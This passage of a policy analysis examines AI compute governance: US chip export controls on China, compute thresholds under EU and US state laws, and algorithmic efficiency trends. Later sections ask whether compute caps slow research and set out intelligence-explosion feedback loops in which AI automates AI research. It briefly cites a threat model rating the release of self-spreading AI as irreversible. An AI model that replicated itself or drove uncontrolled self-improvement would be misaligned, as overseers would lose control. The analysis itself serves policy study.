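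Chinese companies' efforts to obtain American chips are the best evidence that the controls have restricted their supply. The companies would have little reason to seek these chips if they could get enough equally good ones at home. Documents the House of Representatives published in November 2026 show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. According to ChinaTalk, that would have added about as much computing power as China already rents. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

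Some of this demand would exist without controls, because companies such as ByteDance have many users outside China and may want servers near them. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is even weaker evidence, because Nvidia has said that many customers use Singapore for billing and have the chips delivered elsewhere. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at an American think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the share was nearly 20% in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there.

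The new rule has already changed some companies' plans. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments of chips they make for ByteDance, Baidu and some Chinese phone makers. The pauses followed another part of the rule, which makes it harder for factories to show that an advanced chip designed by a Chinese company does not need a licence. Oracle had already cancelled a plan to lease Tencent 100,000 chips in early November, after American officials raised concerns.

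ChinaTalk's modelling also estimates that, by the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of frontier computing power a little over a month later for every tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops, and around six months later if the rule stopped half. Nobody knows how much it will stop, because that depends on how many licences BIS grants, how it interprets the exemption for recommender systems and how many companies evade the rule. If BIS interprets the exemption generously, the rule could leave much of the rented computing power unaffected, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

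The main evidence offered that the controls have failed is the models Chinese companies have trained. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as advanced models trained on chips that complied with the export rules. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on H800s. The H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule than of what a company can do with much weaker chips.

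Chinese companies also kept getting newer American chips after BIS closed that gap. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or smuggling. Fedasiuk says that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand with GB300s, among the most advanced Blackwell chips. These cases show that the controls did not keep frontier hardware from Chinese developers, but they also suggest that those developers still depended on it. A limit that stopped the rentals could therefore constrain them more than the earlier rules did.

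Controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei's and CXMT's work on memory fits this argument. But China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, and it is hard to know how much of the recent progress would have happened without the controls.

Gupta and Reddie raise the more basic objection that many military uses of AI need little computing power. Ukraine's armed forces run models with only millions of parameters on small Nvidia processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A limit of 760 H100s does not affect such systems, but it could affect the uses that BIS names in the new rule, such as large-scale cyber-espionage, if those need frontier models or many copies running at once.

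The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies without preventing them from training strong models. It is too early to judge the rule on rented chips, since existing providers have until February to apply for licences.

### What the gap between Chinese and American models can show

Another way to judge the controls is by how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about 3 months on average. That figure is a poor measure of China's position, because American companies such as Meta also released leading open models during the period.

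A seven-month lag could mean either a severe shortage of computing power or a mild one, depending on how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. If it falls 16-fold a year, the median in MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, a follower seven months behind needs only a fifth of the compute the leader used. If it falls threefold a year, the follower needs a little over half.

The lag also reflects controls with many gaps. Chinese developers trained on H800s, on rented Blackwell chips and on smuggled hardware, so their results do not show how they would have done without that hardware. There is also no China without export controls for comparison. Its companies might have caught up completely, or might still have trailed by several months because American companies started earlier and spent more.

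Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people or AI agents a company can serve. Two countries could have equally capable models while one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies. Chip limits might therefore greatly reduce how widely Chinese companies can use AI, even if the gap between the best models stays the same.

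## How fast do better algorithms weaken limits on scale?

Laws in the EU, California and New York set fixed thresholds for training compute, and American export rules set fixed limits on chips. As algorithms improve, the same compute produces a more capable model, so a limit that covers a dangerous model today may not cover an equally dangerous later one that needs less compute.

### The same capability five years later

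Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, reaching it t years from now takes 10^26 / g^t FLOP. The table shows the result for three of the published values of g: 1.5 for small models, 3 from the 2024 Epoch study and 10 from Ho's guess. It assumes that H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
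|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 | Never |
| 1.5× | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,850 | 5.7 years |
| 3× | 4 × 10^23 | 120 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10^21 | 1, in 29 days | 1 year |

At the lowest rate, the run would still need a cluster that draws several megawatts. At 3 times a year, a Chinese company could finish it in 16 days on 760 H100s, which is about as many as a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the American rule of November 2026. At 10 times a year, anyone with one chip could finish it in a month.

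Computing power per dollar also doubles every 2.1 years, according to a finding cited in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The paper puts the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. After five years, cheaper computing and better algorithms together would cut the cost of the same performance to $1.8 million at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, $55,000 at the middle rate and $130 at the highest.

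A law that lawmakers review every five years might therefore work well at the lowest rate and be nearly useless at the highest. The published estimates don't show which rate applies.

### Why can't catch-up rates simply be extended?

The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, describe how quickly developers matched existing models between 2023 and 2025. If the required compute fell 60-fold a year for five years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only 1.3 × 10^17. A balanced run of that size trains a model with 33 million parameters, less than a fortieth as many as GPT-2, on 650 million tokens, and one H100 could finish it in under six minutes. A model that small seems very unlikely to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP today.

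Part of the measured fall in required compute also came from removing waste, such as Grok 3's excess compute, and developers can remove it only once. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest algorithmic improvements help most in large training runs, progress should slow as the required run gets smaller.

Catching up also requires an existing model to match or distil. If a cap stops anyone from reaching a capability, the slower rates for frontier progress are the better guide to how long the cap will work. A limit that prevents the first dangerous model may therefore work for considerably longer than one introduced after such a model exists.

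### Who benefits from better efficiency?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling training costs. They adapted the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data. Their model is short:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends, f_h turns money into compute, f_a turns compute into performance, and p is the resulting performance. As both functions improve over time, the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same spending buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, which almost anyone could afford. The largest companies could also do much more with their money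 in 2021 than in 2017.

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, a company that trains with 10^27 FLOP can reach it, but a university that trains with 10^23 cannot. The university can reach it once algorithms are a thousand times more efficient. That takes 17 years if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, about six years if the factor is 3, and three years if it is 10. If the company has the same methods, it will still have 10,000 times the university's effective compute then.

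A rule aimed at the frontier, such as a duty to test the most capable models, can remain effective despite a lot of algorithmic progress. The developers with the most compute usually reach new capabilities first, so a regulator who watches them gets early warning. Pilz and colleagues add that these companies have widened their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping many of their methods secret.

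The leaders' advantage in computing power doesn't protect a rule aimed at a fixed danger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become harmless because a better model exists elsewhere. The better model may help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing.

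A hard cap on training runs would weaken this defence further, because the leaders could no longer stay ahead by training larger models, while smaller developers could keep growing until they reached the cap. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers can build the dangerous models. They expect a lasting pause to need global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

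### What did DeepSeek-V3 save?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) compares their final training runs. V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, and Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100s. V3 used about an eleventh of the chip time and did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

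Josephson credits a mixture-of-experts design, a compressed key-value cache and lower-precision arithmetic. Counting the operations shows that the mixture-of-experts design matters most for training. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule C = 6ND, this took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twelfth of Llama's 4 × 10^25. The two companies got roughly the same number of operations per chip-hour, so nearly all the saving came from doing fewer operations. The lower-precision arithmetic may have helped DeepSeek maintain that rate on chips with slower connections, while the compressed cache mainly saves memory when the model is running.

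Most of the twelvefold saving reflects the conventional network design, which Meta chose because it was easier to train reliably. Mixture-of-experts designs were already well known, and Meta could have used one in July. Algorithms therefore did not improve twelvefold in five months, a rate that would amount to almost 400-fold a year.

The widely reported cost of $5.6 million comes from pricing V3's chip time at $2 an hour. According to DeepSeek's technical report, this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and the training of the R1 reasoning model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. American agencies allege that DeepSeek also distilled American models, and the figure would not include the cost of those models either. A company starting from nothing would have had to pay for much of this, but one that copies DeepSeek's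 published method can skip a good deal of the research.

V3 is an awkward case for compute thresholds because it used only a third of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Limits on hardware still constrain such a model somewhat, because at one byte per parameter V3 fills 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of eight H100s.

### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

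Some critics think that compute was a poor measure of danger to begin with. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other threshold. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer, which turned the essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

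Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The parameter counts overstate the difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. That is still a large difference for two models released less than a year apart.

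Her other objections are about what a FLOP count leaves out:

- Two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.
- Developers often build on each other's published models, so it can be unclear whose compute to add up.
- A product may combine several models, none of which crosses the threshold alone.
- President Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid it by keeping biology below half of the training data.

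Inference also weakens limits on training compute, because a model below the threshold can make up some of the difference by using more compute when it runs. Regulators could try to count that compute too, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that the total would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, because it predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, each imperfectly. They defend thresholds as a first filter because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the data or the model. Regulators can then test the models above the threshold and decide what precautions those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should not decide whether a risky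 activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that including a few harmless models does little damage when the duty is as light as registration.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the leading models with much less, but compute thresholds have still worked reasonably well for identifying the very best models.

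This is a good defence of the European and American laws, which use thresholds mostly to trigger reports and tests. It does not justify a treaty that bans training above a threshold, because the threshold alone would determine which models are legal. Such a treaty could ban harmless models above the threshold and allow dangerous ones below it.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

With better algorithms, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, which is a reason for regulators to lower a compute threshold. More developers can also afford that amount, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of them, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

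Whether the EU should lower or raise its compute threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the EU would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 operations within three years to keep covering models of the same capability. About 110 H100s could do that much training in 100 days, so the law would cover many start-ups and some universities. To keep covering only frontier models, the EU would have to raise the threshold roughly as fast as the largest training runs grow.

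Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts itself, much as the EU sets its poverty-risk line at 60% of median income. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. This would keep the number of inspections manageable and follow the frontier. But if half of all models became able to help with a biological attack, most of those models would not be examined.

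The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites advice to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly.

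California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold takes a new law. New York also wrote its threshold into the statute.

Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, the compute threshold would have risen without anyone deciding to raise it. As Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the version that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would have been 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and it would have risen by about 40% a year as chips got cheaper. A cost test like this spares small developers, but it raises the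 threshold over time, whereas catching models at a fixed level of danger would require lowering it as algorithms improve.

### Which changes could governments undo?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments would stop governments from restraining AI later if they decided to. Barnett works at MIRI, and the paper judges each development by how far it would weaken the kind of international ban on large training runs that MIRI favours. It rates 15 of them by how easily governments could reverse them:

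| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring, political influence of AI companies, states refusing inspections, weak deterrence |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips, untracked chip production, training spread over many small clusters, failed research restrictions, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress, new paradigms and inference scaling, developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, releasing AI that can run and spread by itself |

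Almost everything in the bottom row is software, which people can copy and keep. Barnett argues that even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to other countries that no copy remained. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a cluster with only a few could run it.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and some are debatable. The paper rates untracked hardware as difficult to reverse but also says that its widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Even if the exact ratings are wrong, the distinction between hardware and algorithms seems sound, because chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, whereas a published method keeps working.

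Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would apply at almost any date, so it is little help in judging how urgent action is now. It supports starting with measures that impose little burden. Most of the paper's proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, are far less burdensome than a ban.

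### Would a cap store up a sudden jump?

Another objection to caps is that they may only postpone progress and then release it all at once. If chipmakers keep producing while a cap limits the size of training runs, developers end up with far more computing power than they are allowed to use for training. They can draw on this spare capacity, called an overhang, as soon as the cap ends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in February 2023, writing that developing advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition slower because there would be less of a compute overhang.

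Suppose a cap holds training runs at 10^27 FLOP for five years, while the largest run developers could otherwise manage triples each year. When the cap ends, they can train with 243 times as much compute as it allowed. As a rough estimate, this adds 0.92 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, equal to about 20 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Developers could make that gain in a single training run lasting a few months.

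Algorithmic progress would not build up unused under the cap in the same way, because developers would use better algorithms in the models they were still allowed to train. If algorithms kept adding 0.30 units a year, capability would rise by 1.5 units during the five years, compared with 2.4 without the cap. The jump at the end would bring the total rise to 2.4. On these assumptions, the cap delays progress, and developers never get ahead of where they would have been without it.

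The jump could still be dangerous, because several developers might skip intermediate levels of capability at the same time. Without the cap, regulators and companies would have seen each level and had time to respond to it. Governments could avoid this by raising the cap in steps. Tripling it every six months would spread the 243-fold increase over two and a half years. But this works only if the cap ends by agreement, because a major country that withdrew could use all its spare chips immediately.

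The stored capacity might also be smaller than in the example. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train larger models, although demand for inference would sustain much of the investment. Engineers would have no experience with runs 243 times larger, and might need to scale up in several smaller steps to find out which methods still worked.

The size of the overhang depends on what governments limit. A cap on training runs creates the largest overhang because the stock of chips can keep growing. A limit on chip production leaves fewer spare chips that could later be used for training, but it also reduces the computing power available to run existing models.

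## Would limits on computing power also slow algorithmic research?

The calculations so far assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate however little compute researchers have. That may be wrong. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage could slow discovery. Some ideas also save a lot of compute in large models but little or none in small ones, so developers without large clusters gain little from them.

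An algorithm can take little compute to discover and still need a large model to deliver most of its benefit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in 28 hours at 40% of its 16-bit speed. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. If compute had been strictly limited in 2017, researchers could still have invented the transformer but would have missed most of its benefit.

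### How much compute does a discovery take?

Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they built on. For each, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and a short test is enough to check them. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a training run's memory among processors, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

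Barnett then worked out which of these improvements researchers could have developed under a cap on computing power. A cap set at the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

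Losing half the improvements would still slow progress from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.7, if the lost half were worth as much on average as the rest. The compute needed for a given capability would then take 4.2 years to fall tenfold, instead of 2.1. However, the catalogue counts every improvement equally, even though the transformer was worth far more than most.

The catalogue also leaves out a lot of compute. It covers published successes, so it misses failed experiments, early trials and later work to confirm that a method works in large models. It also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett's figures therefore roughly measure the compute used in successful experiments, which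 may be more than those experiments needed.

Among algorithmic improvements that took a significant number of operations to develop, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Cheaper chips account for only about 1.3-fold of this growth. If these trends continue, developing a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The 760 H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence could do that many operations in 38 days. But a laboratory has to test many ideas to find one that works, so a 760-chip limit could slow research by 2028.

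### Do the gains appear only in large models?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a University of Chicago team sorted seven advances by whether they help at every scale or mainly in large models. The team estimated the gains from published results, then tested five of the advances on small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps. The table shows compute-equivalent gains, so a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

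| Advance | Estimate from published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly in large models** | | | |
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| **At every scale** | | | |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
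| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Flash Attention | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | not given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shrinks the key-value cache, which mainly speeds up inference. Both made the smaller model less efficient to train, and the larger one only slightly less efficient. This fits the idea that they work better at larger scale, although neither saved training compute at either size.

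The three advances that were supposed to help at every scale had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but 1.8 in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gain would level off or disappear as models grow. Both models were also tiny by current standards, and the team stopped training them long before they had finished improving.

The published results are better evidence that the largest gains need large amounts of compute. Josephson, a member of the team, credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total gain. He expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of major advances while smaller ones continue. But he notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer or its derivatives. Much of this evidence therefore comes from one breakthrough, and the next one might not need as much compute.

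Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer frontier-sized runs worldwide. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a process that fits both views. Google's researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale and move the best into larger experiments.

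Researchers may also have found improvements for large models because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories had little reason to study methods for small training runs while their compute was growing so fast. A lasting limit would give them more reason to. The historical record may therefore overstate how much a cap would slow progress.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

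Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers have found similar shares at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

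A cap on the size of final training runs would not restrict most research compute, and a company could use the chips this freed up for more experiments. A limit on the total number of chips would directly reduce experiments. How much that would slow research depends on how well researchers can make up for the lost compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this with a standard formula from economics:

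F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is human or AI labour, and γ sets the relative weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to research effort.

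The table shows how much this matters for a limit on compute. In the table, compute and labour have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1.

| Change | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute, same labour | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Same compute, 100 times the labour | 1.98 | 30 |
| A tenth of the compute, 100 times the labour | 0.20 | 27 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 2, a laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers could easily overcome a 90% cut in compute. If σ is 0.5, the extra researchers would hardly help.

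Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In a simple model, these changes give a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. The price of a unit of compute fell, but the compute needed for each frontier-sized experiment rose so fast that each experiment became more expensive. This model gives a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

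The data can't settle which model is right. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some salaries are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much compute as training, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

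If the ratio were wrong but constant, the estimate from the simple model would not change. But the ratio probably changed over time, which is a bigger problem. In the model with frontier-sized experiments, assuming a ratio fixes how many such experiments each company could run, although that number is one of the things that must be measured. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could get better evidence by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

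If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest models, a cap on training runs could speed up research under the cap. Suppose the cap stays at 10^27 FLOP while a company's research compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After five years, the company could run almost 100 times as many experiments of the largest legal size as it could at the start. Without the cap, useful experiments would have kept getting larger and more expensive.

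### What if AI systems do the research?

The number of AI copies a company can run is much larger than the number of researchers it could hire. If those copies could do researchers' work, a shortage of people would no longer limit progress, and AI could help create better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could result. An intelligence explosion is a period in which such feedback makes AI progress very fast.

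Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives these rough estimates:

| Feedback loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and manufacturing methods | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | 10^6 |
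| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5, using energy available on Earth |

The software loop needs no new hardware. If better algorithms let a model run with a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, which can look for further improvements. The other loops increase the quality or number of chips, so they depend on factories and supply chains that governments can already observe and restrict.

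Forethought bases its 50% mainly on past gains in efficiency. In its central estimate, each doubling of research labour brings 1.2 doublings of software progress, and a value above 1 means progress speeds up. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, and the probabilities in the table do not account for obstacles such as regulation. The limits on possible gains are also very uncertain. Forethought's figure for software assumes that training a model as capable as top human experts would at first take 10^29 FLOP, 100,000 times as much as a person's learning takes. It also assumes that software could then improve another ten-million-fold.

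Forethought's later report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

A shortage of experiments could stop the software loop even with unlimited AI researchers. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of a model, but if it uses them to build more capable frontier models, an experiment on one of those models takes as many operations as before. Whitfill and Wu show that if experiments of that size are essential, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because then even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion.

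Any research tasks that only people can do would set another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that research capacity could reach with unlimited effective compute:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity can reach 100 times what people could do alone when σ is 0.5, but only 18 times when σ is 0.2. AI could therefore speed up research greatly before automating all of it, but more computing power would eventually stop helping.

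### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The answer would help show whether a limit on compute would slow AI progress, because this kind of acceleration would not need more chips.

Their answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% increase in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.5%, for example, the elasticity is 0.5. To find the strength of a whole feedback loop, they multiply the elasticities of its steps. Progress speeds up by itself if

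return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is estimated by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and research effort is assumed to have grown at the same rate, which gives a return of 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. A 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

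The remaining question is how much a more capable model adds to research. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%, since 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is that each point of improvement in AI models raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points over that period, taking Opus 4.8 as the latest, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.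 At that rate, a 1% improvement in efficiency would lead to a further improvement of just under 0.6%, so progress would gradually slow without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. A twofold gain would lower the figure from 9% to about 4% per point, and the gain would have to be more than ninefold for the figure to reach 15%. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

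The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, while research effort still triples, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues, the threshold rises to 23%.

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. If many algorithms need scale to work, their benefit will shrink while compute stays fixed, and the threshold will be higher. To illustrate an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues use the formula

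capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect until compute grows.

Another of their formulas, useful as a check, estimates the effect of capability on research from the value of a better model and the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. They estimate from older experiments on inference that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, about half of research spending would have to go to running AI systems to reach the 15% threshold, and nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share.

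Tests of AI agents also suggest that the returns from running extra copies diminish quickly. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a single run. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The test covered one narrow task, and later agents may do better.

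#### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from this and other company reports. All of them are self-reported:

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers' estimates of their gain in productivity | About 4-fold |
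| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8-fold growth from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often its best model made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | 100-fold growth in the six months to July 2026 |

These figures suggest that AI does much more of the work than it did in 2024, but they don't measure how much faster research goes. Engineers can write more code without making more discoveries. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher's work overall would be only 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. OpenAI's figure describes how much compute the company uses, and a share that grows 100-fold may still be small if it started very small.

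Companies that sell AI also benefit when people think it is improving quickly. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but these too were their own estimates.

### How long does each round take?

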